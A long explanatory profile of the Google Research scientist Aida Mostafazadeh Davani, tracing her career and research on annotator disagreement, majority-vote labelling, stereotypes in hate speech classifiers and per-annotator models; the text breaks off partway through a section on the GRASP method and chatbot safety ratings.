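# Aida Mostafazadeh Davani: career and research from USC to Google Research

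## Who is Aida Mostafazadeh Davani, and what path led to Google Research?

Aida Mostafazadeh Davani is a computer scientist at Google Research who studies the people who label text as hateful or harmless so that AI systems can learn from their answers. Davani earned a doctorate at the University of Southern California (USC), in a laboratory that combines psychology and computer science, and joined Google in August 2022. Davani's research covers hate speech detection, stereotypes and how language models describe national cultures. Most of it concerns whose judgement becomes the label a machine learns from when people disagree about what is hateful or offensive.

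Davani's papers appear under both "Aida Mostafazadeh Davani" and "Aida Davani", which publication lists often show as two different people, so searching for only one name misses some of the work.

### How three opinions become one label

Most classifiers learn from examples that people have already sorted. These people are called annotators, or raters, and their work is called annotation. Suppose a company wants a hate speech classifier, a program that decides whether new text is hate speech. It collects thousands of comments and shows each one to three annotators. One comment reads, "People from the valley should stick to work they can manage." Two annotators have never met anyone from the valley. They find the remark rude but mark it "not hateful". The third grew up there, has heard the line since childhood as a way of calling valley people stupid, and marks it "hateful".

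Training usually calls for one label per comment, so the company takes a majority vote, keeping the label that most annotators gave and dropping the rest. The comment goes into the training data as "not hateful", exactly like a comment on which all three annotators agreed.

Majority voting often does no harm, since annotators skim, misclick and misread their instructions, and a vote among three corrects many of these mistakes. It causes problems when the disagreement is genuine. If annotators from the valley consistently mark remarks of this kind as hateful and are always outvoted, the classifier learns the outsiders' view as fact.

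This can happen easily. Suppose one annotator in five comes from the valley, and the company draws three at random for each comment. Valley people will then be the majority for only about one comment in ten (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ ≈ 0.10). *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) relays a similar argument from research published in 2023, that the majority vote "may be systematically wrong" where the group that a statement targets is a minority of the annotators. Testing may not expose the problem, because companies commonly test a classifier on comments labelled by the same kind of vote, so a classifier that ignores valley people altogether could get a perfect score.

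The problem has returned with chatbots. A safety label is a human judgement of whether content, often an AI system's output, is harmful or acceptable. If a chatbot produces the valley remark and the same three people rate it, it passes as safe by two votes to one. Developers use such labels to both train and test models.

### Tehran and the early work on smart environments

Davani earned a bachelor's degree (2009–2014) and a master's degree (2014–2017) in software engineering at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, according to Davani's curriculum vitae. From 2014 to 2016 Davani was a research assistant in Sharif's Ambient Intelligence lab. Ambient intelligence means building computers into rooms and homes so that these spaces respond to the people in them. Davani's research at Sharif was unrelated to hate speech.

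The computer science bibliography dblp lists two conference papers from 2015 and a journal article from 2018 that Davani wrote with Ali Asghar Nazari Shirehjini, Sara Daraei and others. The 2015 papers present a "meta user interface", roughly a control layer through which a person can see and control many devices in one place. One of them concerns ambient assisted living, meaning homes equipped to help older or disabled people live independently, and its title gives the goal as "understandable and predictable" interaction. When the journal article, *Towards interacting with smarter systems*, was published, Davani, its first author, was already in California and working on something else.

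### Dehghani's laboratory at USC

Mostafazadeh Davani began the doctorate in 2017 with a Hopper Scholarship from USC's computer science department, followed by research assistantships funded by the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health. The adviser was Morteza Dehghani, an associate professor of psychology and computer science. *USC Student Develops AI Tools To Tackle Hate Speech, Hate Crimes* (Dawson, 2020) describes Dehghani's Computational Social Science Laboratory as applying computer science methods to problems of human behaviour and psychology.

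The lab borrows in both directions, and sometimes uses a theory from psychology to find out what has gone wrong in a computer model. In her studies of hate speech classifiers, for example, Davani starts from the stereotype content model, the theory that people judge groups by warmth and competence, and looks for the same pattern in annotators' labels and in the classifiers' mistakes.

Davani has also used computer models to study people. A 2019 paper by Maury Courtland, Davani and colleagues followed up on an earlier finding that groups with different media habits scored differently on two cognitive tests. The researchers trained a neural network on the media each group consumed, then measured how well it predicted the target words in the tests. The network's predictions correlated with people's scores on a test of hearing words through noise, but not on a test of reading span. At least one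 test that looks the same for everybody therefore seems to depend in part on the language a person has been exposed to. Annotation raises a similar concern, because annotators bring different histories to identical instructions.

The largest project of this second kind took years to appear. With Andrea Vial, Dehghani and others, Davani analysed the scripts of 98 children's television programmes from 1960 to 2018, about 6,600 episodes and 16 million words. According to the abstract on Davani's Google Research profile, words for men and boys referred to the person acting, rather than the person acted upon, more often than words for women and girls did. This gap stayed stable throughout the period, while some biases in the words' meanings weakened and others grew. Davani's curriculum vitae listed the study as in preparation, with a corpus of 95 shows and with Vial and Davani as equal contributors.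 *Psychological Science* published it in 2025, three years after Davani left USC.

The lab's other main interest was morality. With many co-authors, Davani published the *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* (2020), a collection of 35,000 tweets that annotators marked for moral sentiment. "Moral foundations" are kinds of moral concern, such as care, loyalty and purity, and a standard questionnaire measures how much each matters to a person. The USC research sought to explain the tweets, whereas Davani later used the questionnaire at Google to study the annotators.

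Davani told Dawson in 2020 that "we first have to know these biases exist", although some people expect machine learning to find a system's biases by itself. The lab therefore identifies a bias in society first and then traces how it gets into the model. In the same interview, Davani said she chose this field over the pursuit of more accurate models to work out "who is being hurt". Dawson's article is university publicity, so its praise counts for little, but it is a useful record of what Davani thought two years before finishing the doctorate.

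### From intern to research scientist

In May 2021 Davani became a research intern in Google's Ethical AI team. According to an August news item on Davani's website, the collaboration would continue until December, with Davani as a student researcher. Davani's work with Vinodkumar Prabhakaran and Mark Díaz produced two papers in 2021, both about what dataset builders and modellers should do with the individual labels that a majority vote discards.

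The papers with Prabhakaran and Díaz treat annotator disagreement as information worth keeping, whereas the earlier hate speech studies at USC had looked at annotators chiefly as a source of bias. Davani defended the doctoral thesis in April 2022, and its title suggests a combination of the two approaches: "Integrating Annotator Biases into Modeling Subjective Language Classification Tasks". A subjective task is one on which careful readers can differ without any of them being wrong.

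Davani joined Google Research as a research scientist in August 2022. The website lists the team as Responsible AI, while the curriculum vitae lists it as Technology, AI, Society and Culture (TASC), which was part of the larger Responsible AI effort. According to Google Research's *Responsible AI*, that larger group does foundational research and works with other parts of the company so that products follow Google's AI Principles.

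Wilcox (2023), in *Responsible AI at Google Research*, described TASC's work and named Davani among the fifteen colleagues who contributed to the account. Their backgrounds ranged from computer science and social science to digital media and urban science. One part of the programme covers culture and communities, and includes evaluations that fit the places where people use a system. Another covers how developers build AI, where Wilcox mentions methods "to account for rater disagreement and rater diversity", which closely match the subject of Davani's thesis.

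A short biography on the conference video site Underline describes the aim more broadly as using established social-scientific theories and methods to make language technology more representative of the complexity of human societies. This is Dehghani's approach, applied at Google.

### The main collaborators

Prabhakaran is Davani's most regular co-author at Google. He earned a doctorate in computer science from Columbia University in 2015, then worked at Stanford with the linguist and computer scientist Dan Jurafsky. An older Google Research biography describes his use of language technology to study large social problems, including racial disparities in policing and incivility at work. According to his Tech Policy Press contributor page, he is a Senior Staff Research Scientist and co-leads TASC, with a focus on global and cross-cultural questions about AI.

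Díaz was also on the TASC team in 2023. Nearly all the papers Díaz and Davani wrote together are about annotators. They include the two from 2021 and two later studies of how people in different parts of the world judge offensive language. Dylan Baker co-wrote the later two, which produced D3CODE, a dataset with labels from more than 4,000 annotators in 21 countries.

Lora Aroyo, who works at Google DeepMind, argued in a 2015 paper with Chris Welty that annotator disagreement carries information. Studying that disagreement takes many raters. Aroyo's DICES-990 dataset contains 990 conversations with chatbots and has an average of 52 people rating each for safety, while many datasets use three. In 2024 Aroyo, Davani, Prabhakaran, Díaz and five others published GRASP, a method for detecting whether members of a group agree with one another more than they agree with outsiders. Aroyo's work was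 still connected to Davani's in 2026. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) searched for safety datasets that record both their raters' demographics and where those raters come from. Of 1,062 candidate records, eight qualified, including D3CODE.

Davani's work with Sunipa Dev is about stereotypes and, more recently, culture. Dev is a Senior Research Scientist and tech lead at Google Research, where the stated goal is AI that is useful to most of the world's population. Dev's doctoral work at the University of Utah was on the geometry of word embeddings, the lists of numbers a program uses to represent words, and much of it dealt with measuring and removing bias in them. Dev and Davani co-authored SeeGULL (2023) with other researchers. It is a dataset of stereotypes about people from 178 countries.

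### The Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms

Davani has also helped organise the Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms (WOAH). The workshop gathers researchers who build or criticise computational methods for "detecting, classifying and modelling online abuse", in the words of the *WOAH* page from the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society for language technology. Davani joined the organisers as a doctoral student and co-edited the proceedings each year from 2021 to 2024. The 2021 workshop included a contest to detect which groups hateful memes attack and how, and three teams submitted descriptions of their systems.

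The 2023 workshop, held at a major conference in Toronto, came closest to Davani's own research. The theme in WOAH's call for papers was "subjectivity and disagreement in abusive language data", a subject that a few papers had addressed in 2021. The organisers, who included Röttger, Chung and Davani, planned to close the day with a panel on the theme. Prabhakaran was one of the six keynote speakers due to take part.

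The curriculum vitae, from about 2023, lists the organising role as "2021 – Present", which is now out of date. Davani last co-edited the workshop's proceedings in 2024, with Chung, Talat and colleagues' *Proceedings of the 8th Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms*. Davani is not an editor of Calabrese, de Kock and colleagues' *Proceedings of the 9th Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms* (2025), and is not listed as an organiser of the tenth workshop, in October 2026.

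Davani's research has an audience in both psychology and computational linguistics. In February 2024, Davani was due to give a keynote on computational psychology at a meeting attached to the convention of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Later that year, Davani co-edited the industry papers of NAACL, the North American conference on computational linguistics.

### The present role

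Davani was still at Google Research in 2026. *Cultural Authenticity* (MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues), dated April 7, 2026, lists that affiliation and credits the first two authors with equal contributions. Google's profile page for "Aida Davani" was live in July 2026.

Davani's exact title and team are less certain, and the profile page mentions neither. The title "research scientist" comes from the 2022 appointment and later biographies, and the evidence that Davani belonged to TASC dates from 2023. Dev's website now lists Dev in a Google Research organisation called Future of AI and Society, but this doesn't prove that Davani is also in it.

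## What did the doctoral research find about bias in hate speech detection?

Davani's doctoral research found that hate speech classifiers wrongly flag posts about some social groups more often than posts about others, and that these differences partly match social stereotypes of the groups. The reason for this match is less clear. Davani and colleagues at USC also developed two training methods that reduced such errors in models from 2020 and 2021.

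### Finding hate crimes in local news

An early study, *Reporting the Unreported* (Davani, Yeh and colleagues, 2019), dealt with hate crimes rather than hate speech. The FBI's hate crime figures depend on local police agencies, and only 12.6% of the agencies in its report for 2017 recorded any hate crime. The Miami Police Department recorded none. The researchers tried to fill some of the gaps with articles from Patch, a website for very local news. They collected about 370,000 articles on fires and crime from 1,217 US cities.

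Annotators marked about 5,000 of these articles as reporting a hate crime or not. The researchers then trained a neural network to score every sentence in an article and average the two or three highest scores, since a few sentences can be enough to show what an article is about. The model reached an F1 score of 82.9 on test articles. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of a classifier's positive labels that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. A much simpler method based on word counts scored 81.6, so the neural network was only slightly better at detecting reports of hate crimes.

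The model flagged 3,152 articles in the whole collection, including 678 from 286 cities that were missing from the FBI's hate crime reports. After removing duplicates, the researchers read the remaining 658 and confirmed that 315 reported hate crimes. Many of the false alarms were stories that mentioned a minority group but reported no hate crime, a mistake much like the one hate speech classifiers make. One such story was about a suspicious substance delivered to an office of the Council on American-Islamic Relations.

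To see how fully local news covers hate crimes, the researchers trained similar models to find homicides and kidnappings. In 159 cities that had news and FBI figures for all three crimes, they divided the model's count for each crime by the FBI's. The ratio was significantly lower for hate crimes than for the other two. Some of that gap may come from repeat coverage, because one murder can produce many articles. Still, a larger share of hate crimes seems to go unreported in local news, and the model cannot find a crime that no journalist wrote about, so Davani and colleagues call their estimates lower bounds. That term fits the 315 confirmed articles better than the raw count, which is inflated by false alarms.

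### The Gab Hate Corpus

Most of the later USC studies rely on one dataset, described in *Introducing the Gab Hate Corpus* (Kennedy, Atari, Davani and colleagues, 2022). It contains 27,665 posts from Gab, a social network popular with the American far right. At least three annotators labelled each post, using a scheme that draws on law, psychology and sociology and records which group a post targets. According to *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021), the corpus defines hate speech as language that demeans or dehumanises people, attacks their dignity, encourages violence or promotes a hateful ideology such as white supremacy.

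The 18 annotators were psychology research assistants who had studied a coding manual and passed a test of about thirty messages. They still disagreed often. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2021) reports their agreement as 0.23, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A measure better suited to data in which one label is rare gave 0.67.

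### Do annotators' stereotypes affect their labels?

The doctorate's central study tests whether disagreement over the Gab posts has a pattern. It uses the stereotype content model, which describes stereotypes by warmth (whether a group seems to mean well) and competence (whether it seems able to act on its intentions). Americans tend to see elderly people as warm but not competent, rich people as competent but not warm, and homeless people as neither.

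In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023) first studied novice annotators. They recruited 1,228 US adults, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans, and kept the 857 who passed checks on their understanding of the task. Participants rated a typical member of each of eight groups, including immigrants, Muslims, women and liberals, from 1 to 8 on friendliness, helpfulness and peacefulness, which measured warmth, and on intelligence, which measured competence. They then labelled 56 Gab posts, seven about each group, chosen because the original annotators had disagreed about them.

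People who saw a group as more competent labeled more posts as hate speech against it. Each extra point of perceived competence went with 3% more hate labels. The effect is small, since the difference between ratings of 1 and 8 is about 23%, or roughly five posts out of seven labeled hateful instead of four. Perceived warmth made no significant difference. Davani and colleagues suggest that novice annotators may overlook attacks on groups they consider incompetent.

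Each extra competence point was also associated with about 25% lower odds of disagreeing with other participants. This result needs some care because the printed formula for disagreement counts the people a participant agreed with, presumably by mistake, since the rest of the paper treats the measure as disagreement. The survey is also limited because people may hide their prejudices, and the average competence ratings were all fairly high, from 5.8 for communists to 7.7 for Jewish people.

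### Stereotypes in language and in the classifier's errors

The corpus contains no survey of its 18 annotators' stereotypes, so the researchers measured stereotypes in language instead. They used word embeddings built from English Wikipedia, which represent words as lists of numbers and give similar lists to words that appear in similar contexts. A group's competence score is the average similarity between its name and 192 words associated with competence. Its warmth score is calculated the same way, using 184 words associated with warmth. "Man" had the highest competence score and "elder" the highest warmth score.

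For each post, disagreement is the share of annotator pairs that gave different labels. If two annotators say "hateful" and one says "not hateful", two of the three pairs disagree, which gives 0.67. Among the 5,535 posts that named at least one group, annotators disagreed less when the group scored higher on competence or warmth. The reported coefficients are large (−5.27 for competence and −2.62 for warmth), but the scores vary little. An increase of one standard deviation, a typical difference between groups, corresponds to about 19% lower odds of disagreement for competence and 8% for warmth.

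The majority labels showed the opposite pattern to the novices' labels. Posts about groups with high competence scores were less likely to count as hate speech. Davani and colleagues suggest that the trained annotators, who were mostly young, educated and liberal, may have been especially alert to attacks on marginalised groups. Another explanation they offer is that Gab users may write more hateful posts about groups with low competence scores, in which case the labels could be fair.

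The survey and the embeddings also probably don't measure the same thing. Across the eight groups in the survey, the correlation between the two measures is −0.07 for competence and 0.09 for warmth. Eight groups are too few to settle the matter, but these correlations are not evidence that Americans consider a group competent if it scores high on competence in Wikipedia's language. The researchers do distinguish the two, calling the stereotypes in language "normative".

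Finally, they trained three kinds of classifier on the corpus. Two used BERT and RoBERTa, language models that developers often adapted for such tasks at the time, and the third was a simpler statistical model based on word counts. In each of 100 rounds, they trained each classifier on a random 80% of the posts and tested it on the rest. None was very accurate. The average F1 scores were 48.2 for BERT, 47.7 for RoBERTa and 35.4 for the word-count model.

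All three models raised more false alarms for groups with lower warmth and competence scores. For BERT, a one-point rise in competence was associated with 20.3% fewer false alarms, and a one-point rise in warmth with 8.4% fewer. The competence scores range only from −0.03 to 0.22, so it is unclear what a "point" means, and the direction of these relationships is more informative than their size. Each post also appears in about twenty test rounds, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. Error rates still differed widely between individual groups. BERT wrongly flagged every harmless post that mentioned "bisexual", but only about 3% of those that mentioned "Buddhist".

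The pattern did not hold for missed hate speech. BERT and the simpler model missed more of it when the group had a low competence score, while RoBERTa missed more when the score was high.

### How the findings changed between versions

The earliest version, *Hatred is in the Eye of the Annotator* (Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2020), is a one-page conference abstract that covers trained annotators and a classifier but doesn't mention a novice survey. Dawson reported at the time that it found people were less likely to apply a hate label when a group seemed competent but not warm, and more likely when it seemed warm but not competent, as with women and immigrants. The 2023 version supports only part of this. Competence still predicts fewer hate labels in the corpus, but warmth has no significant effect on them, and the novices' labels show the opposite pattern.

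The 2021 preprint added the survey but tested only BERT. Based on that model, it reported that classifiers make both errors, false alarms and missed hate speech, more often for groups that people see as cold and incompetent. The published version tested two more models, and only the finding about false alarms remained. The title also changed from "human-like" to "normative" stereotypes.

### What the correlations can show

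Davani and colleagues write that stereotypes "impact" annotation, which goes further than their evidence because they did not test whether changing people's stereotypes changed their labels. A participant who considers a group intelligent may also know more of its members or follow news about it more closely, and either could explain the extra hate labels. Posts about different groups also differ in content. The researchers found the same results after allowing for how often each group appears in the corpus, but that doesn't account for how hateful the posts about each group are. Showing annotators identical posts with only the group's name changed would be a stronger test.

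*Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026), which analyses a different hate speech corpus, takes a similarly cautious approach to annotators' race. It treats race-linked differences as differences in which cues are associated with higher ratings, "not as stable properties of racial groups or individual annotators".

The stereotype study provides good evidence that false alarms are more common for some groups than others, at least for English posts on one unusual website. It is weaker evidence that annotators' prejudices cause the difference, because a classifier could learn to associate the word "bisexual" with hate speech just from seeing it mostly in hateful posts.

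### Teaching classifiers to look past group names

In *USC student Aida Davani tackles hate speech through AI*, an interview with the student newspaper the Daily Trojan from around the time of the 2020 conference, Davani encouraged researchers to question their field's common practices before following them. She said social phenomena were outside her expertise, and she preferred to rely on a solid background there rather than on her own observations.

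One such practice is judging a classifier by its accuracy alone. Davani told Dawson that finding out who is being hurt matters more, and a classifier can score well while it keeps flagging harmless posts about gay people. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (Kennedy, Jin and colleagues, 2020), which Davani co-wrote, addressed this problem. The paper's BERT classifier flagged a New York Times sentence about ethnic hatred in Africa, apparently because the sentence contained the word "black".

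Deleting group names from the text to reduce bias also makes the classifier miss real hate speech. Kennedy and colleagues instead estimated how much each group name contributed to the classifier's output. They measured the average change in the hate score when they hid the name, while varying the words around it. During training, they added a penalty that grew with the square of this contribution. The penalty discouraged the classifier from treating the name itself as a sign of hate, but still let it learn that the name is hateful in combination with certain other words.

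They tested the result on Gab posts and on 12,500 New York Times texts that contained group names and that they assumed to be free of hate speech. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

| Version of BERT | F1 on Gab posts | New York Times texts correctly passed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.9 | 77.8% |
| Group names deleted | 63.4 | 89.8% |
| Light penalty | 69.5 | 83.2% |
| Heavy penalty | 66.7 | 90.1% |

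The heavy penalty cut false alarms on the news texts from about 22% to 10%, with little loss in performance on Gab. The light penalty raised F1 by less than the normal variation between runs, so it is safer to say F1 held steady. On a second dataset, from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, F1 barely changed and the share of news texts correctly left unflagged rose from 92.3% to as much as 95.4%.

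The improved classifier was still limited. Kennedy and colleagues give the example of a post that recalls that Donald Trump had insulted Haiti, El Salvador and Africa, then adds that he was only telling the truth. Recognising the prejudice in this post requires background knowledge and connecting one sentence with the next.

### When one group's name can replace another's

Another way to reduce bias is to swap the group name in a sentence and require the classifier to give the same answer. This works for a sentence like "I am gay", but hate speech often relies on stereotypes about a particular group. A demand that Mexicans go back to their countries keeps its meaning if "Hispanics" replaces "Mexicans", but not if "women" does.

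In *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021) required a classifier to treat two sentences equally only when swapping one group name for another was plausible. They used GPT-2, an early text-generating model, to estimate how likely each sentence was with each of 77 group names. A swap counted only if the new sentence was at least as likely as the original. For those pairs, they penalised the classifier during training for any difference between its scores for the two sentences. The researchers made use of the stereotypes GPT-2 had learned from its training text, which helped to show which sentences were about a particular group.

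To check the method, three annotators tried to guess the missing group name in 500 posts that GPT-2 had marked as specific to one group. They chose correctly from four options 75% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When they had to choose the better of two swaps, they agreed with the model in 63% of cases, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The annotators were the paper's authors. They preferred experts with a shared understanding of hate speech because they thought such people would be "less subjective", which is hard to reconcile with the disagreement among the Gab Hate Corpus's trained annotators.

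The training itself worked better. On Gab, F1 stayed at 73.3, while the difference in scores between neutral sentences that varied only in the group name fell from 1.99 to 0.87. The spread between groups in false alarms on New York Times sentences also fell, from 6.6 to 2.4. On Stormfront, F1 rose from 78.5 to 82.0 and the spread fell from 11.5 to 2.0. However, the classifier's success at finding real hate speech on Stormfront varied slightly more between groups than before. These F1 scores aren't comparable with those in the other studies, which prepared the data and trained the models differently.

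### After BERT

The research used older models such as BERT, from 2018, and GPT-2, from 2019. Large language models have since taken over much of this work. They can judge a post against a written policy without first training on thousands of labelled examples, although smaller classifiers remain useful where speed and cost matter. The error rates above are therefore weak evidence about current systems. The remedies are also hard to apply to current systems because both change how a model is trained, which a company renting access to another developer's model usually can't do. The tests are easier to reuse, since anyone can swap the group names in a set of posts and see whether a newer model's answers change.

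Both remedies also treat the corpus's labels as correct, so a classifier could treat every group name fairly and still learn only the majority's view of what is hateful. Davani and colleagues recommended recruiting more varied annotators and modelling their disagreements instead of discarding them, which Davani was already doing with colleagues at Google.

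## What does Davani propose when annotators disagree?

Davani proposes keeping every annotator's labels, training a model to predict each annotator's answer separately, and taking a vote only at the end, if at all. The proposal comes from the two 2021 papers with Prabhakaran and Díaz. Larger teams at Google, including Davani, have since used individual labels to study which groups see harm in AI output where others do not.

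### Whose labels does the majority vote lose?

In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz (2021) compared each annotator's labels with the majority labels for the same texts. They used the Gab Hate Corpus, GoEmotions (Reddit comments in which 82 annotators marked emotions) and a sentiment dataset with 1,481 annotators. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa (0 is chance-level agreement, 1 is perfect).

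Majority labels represented some annotators better than others. Most annotators had roughly similar scores for joy, but for disgust 27 of the 82 scored below 0.3, and in the sentiment dataset more than 450 people had very low agreement with the majority. The real gap is probably wider, because each text had only about four labels and an annotator's own label counts towards the majority.

Low agreement can come from carelessness as well as from a different point of view, so the researchers also looked for differences between groups. In the sentiment dataset, White annotators had an average agreement of 0.42 with the majority labels and Black annotators 0.37, a statistically significant difference. Gender and political affiliation made no significant difference. The racial gap is small compared with the variation within each group (standard deviations of 0.26 and 0.27), so race poorly predicts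 how well the majority labels represent an individual annotator. The reported test also implies about 2,390 data points, more than the number of annotators in the dataset, so its result warrants some caution.

The paper ends by recommending that dataset publishers release each annotator's labels, preferably anonymously, and add demographic information where they can do so responsibly. They should also document how they recruited and selected annotators and assigned texts to them. The case for releasing individual labels is especially strong because users can compute a majority vote from them but can't do the reverse.

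### One model with an output for each annotator

Majority voting can also produce inconsistent labels. Suppose two posts contain the same insult, and a different group of three annotators labels each one. If one group votes two to one for "hateful" and the other votes two to one against, a classifier receives opposite labels for similar posts, even if all six annotators applied their own standards consistently.

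In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran compared four ways of training a classifier. All four use BERT as an encoder, which turns each post into a list of 768 numbers as input to the rest of the model.

- **Baseline:** one encoder and one output, trained on the majority labels.
- **Ensemble:** a separate model for each of the 18 Gab annotators, trained only on that person's labels.
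- **Multi-label:** one shared encoder and a single output layer that gives 18 answers at once.
- **Multi-task:** one shared encoder and a separate output layer for each annotator.

Most annotators never saw most posts, so during training the multi-task model counts its errors on a post only for the annotators who labelled it. These errors adjust both those annotators' own layers and the shared encoder, so predictions for an annotator with few labels still benefit from what the encoder learns from everyone else's. For a new post, the model predicts how each of the 18 annotators would label it, and a majority vote combines these predictions into one label if an application needs one.

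| Design | F1 on majority labels | F1 on individual labels | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 57.32 | not applicable | 20.5 |
| Ensemble | 53.54 | 60.94 | 158.4 |
| Multi-label | 56.94 | 60.65 | 22.8 |
| Multi-task | 59.49 | 63.20 | 22.3 |

The multi-task model predicted the majority label better than the baseline, a model trained on majority labels, and took only about two minutes longer to train. The ensemble took more than seven times as long as the baseline and did worse, presumably because some of its 18 models had too few labels to learn from. The multi-task model had a higher F1 score than the baseline because its hate speech labels were correct more often (59% of the time, against about 50%), but it found less of the hate speech (60%, against 69%). A platform whose priority is catching hate speech might still prefer the baseline.

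The results on GoEmotions were weaker. With all 82 annotators, the multi-task model beat the baseline on joy and sadness but lost on anger, disgust, fear and surprise. Of these annotators, 29 had fewer than 1,000 labels in the training data, and some had never marked a particular emotion as present. When the researchers kept only the 53 most active annotators, the multi-task model beat the baseline on four of the six emotions. All six differences were then below two points, and the ranges of scores from repeated runs largely overlapped. This suggests that the two methods performed about equally well on emotions.

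### Predicting where people will disagree

Eighteen predicted answers also show how divided the annotators are likely to be. Davani and colleagues measure disagreement about a post as

(number of yes votes × number of no votes) / (total votes)²

The result is 0 when everyone agrees and reaches its maximum, 0.25, when the votes split evenly. One post in the Gab Hate Corpus asks whether the Democrats are guilty of treason. One of its four annotators called it hateful, which gives (1 × 3) / 4² ≈ 0.19. The multi-task model predicted that seven of the 18 annotators would call it hateful, which gives (7 × 11) / 18² ≈ 0.24. The majority was "not hateful" in both the actual and predicted votes, but the baseline labelled the post as hate speech. Nobody can check the figure of seven, because most of the 18 never rated the post.

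Across the Gab posts, the predicted disagreement matched the annotators' actual disagreement better than two standard estimates of uncertainty. It also helped flag mistakes, averaging 0.049 when the multi-task model predicted the majority label correctly and 0.170 when it didn't. A moderation team could let the software handle posts on which nearly all 18 predictions agree and send the rest to a person.

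*Dealing with Disagreements* also suggests that a platform could treat a very uncertain "not hateful" prediction as "hateful", because the model is likely to have missed a hateful post. That seems too strong. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, count only 2,599 hateful posts among about 27,600 in the corpus. At the multi-task model's accuracy, the harmless posts it correctly labels would outnumber the hateful posts it misses by more than twenty to one. Even if only a small share of those harmless posts were uncertain, they could outnumber the misses. Relabelling every uncertain post as hateful would then create many false alarms, so it is better to use the uncertainty score to select posts for human review.

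Modelling each annotator may also be unnecessary for finding contested texts. Davani and colleagues trained another model to predict disagreement directly, and it did about as well as the multi-task model. Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025), in *Will Annotators Disagree?*, found a large advantage for the direct approach when annotators had to identify the values behind an argument, such as achievement or personal security. Their direct models had F1 scores of 65 to 80. Models that predicted four annotators' answers and then compared them scored 25 to 36, below the 51 for random guessing, and the design closest to Davani's scored lowest. The comparison somewhat favoured the direct models, because the researchers could balance the training data only for them. Still, the direct approach is probably the better one to try first for someone who only needs to know which texts are contested.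 Unlike Davani's model, however, it cannot show which annotators would object.

### Annotators with few labels, or none

Davani and colleagues acknowledged that the multi-task method needs enough labels from each annotator, and they worried about how much computation it would require for datasets with thousands of annotators. The method also has no output layer for a person who was not in the training data.

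Scaling to many annotators has turned out to be the smaller problem. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues ran the multi-task design with 5,002 annotators, who each gave about 22 labels. According to Xu and Jurgens's survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026), newer models represent each annotator by a list of numbers instead of a separate output layer, which makes it easier to handle thousands of people with few labels each.

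How well a model predicts a person's labels may also depend less on how many labels that person gave than on how often they disagree with others. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested 15 algorithms, including Davani's multi-task model, on 46 datasets. They found no significant evidence that predictions were worse for people who had given fewer labels, but predictions were significantly worse for people who often disagreed with others. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a different model, which judges how two pieces of text relate to each other.

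This is a serious problem for methods meant to preserve minority views, since they work worst for the people a majority vote would exclude. Some of these people may be careless, though, and no model can predict random mistakes. The result from Lowmanstone and colleagues also combines all 15 algorithms, so it doesn't show how badly Davani's model is affected.

Davani and colleagues suggested grouping annotators who tend to agree and giving each group one output. Belay and colleagues tried this by measuring how often each pair of annotators agreed on texts both had labelled, then sorting the annotators into a few clusters, usually three. Each cluster voted on its own label, and the model learned these labels.

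Their study covers 40 datasets in 18 languages, but in most of them the same few people had labelled every text, which left too few annotators to cluster. Clustering improved the multi-task model in 11 of the 15 comparisons where they used it and made it worse in four. On the Gab data, the model scored 73.6 with clusters, 71.9 with individual annotators and 47.4 with ordinary majority-vote training. The difference between clusters and individuals is within the normal variation between runs. (These scores average F1 over both classes, so they are not comparable with those in the table above.) On Igbo hate speech, modelling individuals scored higher than clustering, at 88.2 against 84.0.

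Clustering makes better use of scarce labels, but an annotator can still be outvoted by the majority within a cluster. Belay and colleagues also judged their models by how well they predicted the overall majority label. Their results therefore support clustering as a way to build a more accurate classifier, but provide little evidence about whether it represents minorities better.

None of this helps predict a new annotator's ratings. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) adapted Llama 3, a large language model with 8 billion parameters, to predict individual ratings in five tasks, including chatbot safety. Giving the model an annotator's ID number considerably improved its predictions for people in the training data. For new people, neither an ID number nor their age, gender, race and education meaningfully improved predictions over the text alone.

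### Does it help to know an annotator's group?

In a 2023 study, Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether demographic information could fill gaps in an annotator's record. They added layers to Davani's multi-task model that annotators of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation shared. As a control, they also assigned annotators to groups at random.

Using the real groups did not significantly improve predictions of who would find a comment toxic. For women's labels, for example, the average F1 was 62.23 without group layers, 62.25 with real gender groups and 62.41 with random ones. The study was limited to annotators living in the United States, and the researchers tested one attribute at a time, so they could have missed an effect specific to, say, older women without a degree. The 2025 experiments combined four attributes, and demographics slightly improved predictions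 for annotators whose labels the model had been trained on. Most of that improvement came from annotators with a unique combination of attributes, which the model could use to identify them.

These findings support Davani's choice to model individuals. Demographic information is still useful, because two groups can differ on average even when membership predicts little about any one person. The "ecological fallacy" in the 2023 title is the mistake of assuming that a group's average describes each member. A dataset's publisher needs demographics to check whether the annotators include the people a system will affect, and whether majority labels suit some groups better than others.

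### GRASP and chatbot safety

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, which Davani co-wrote and which appeared at a conference in 2024, measure such group differences with a "group association index":

agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

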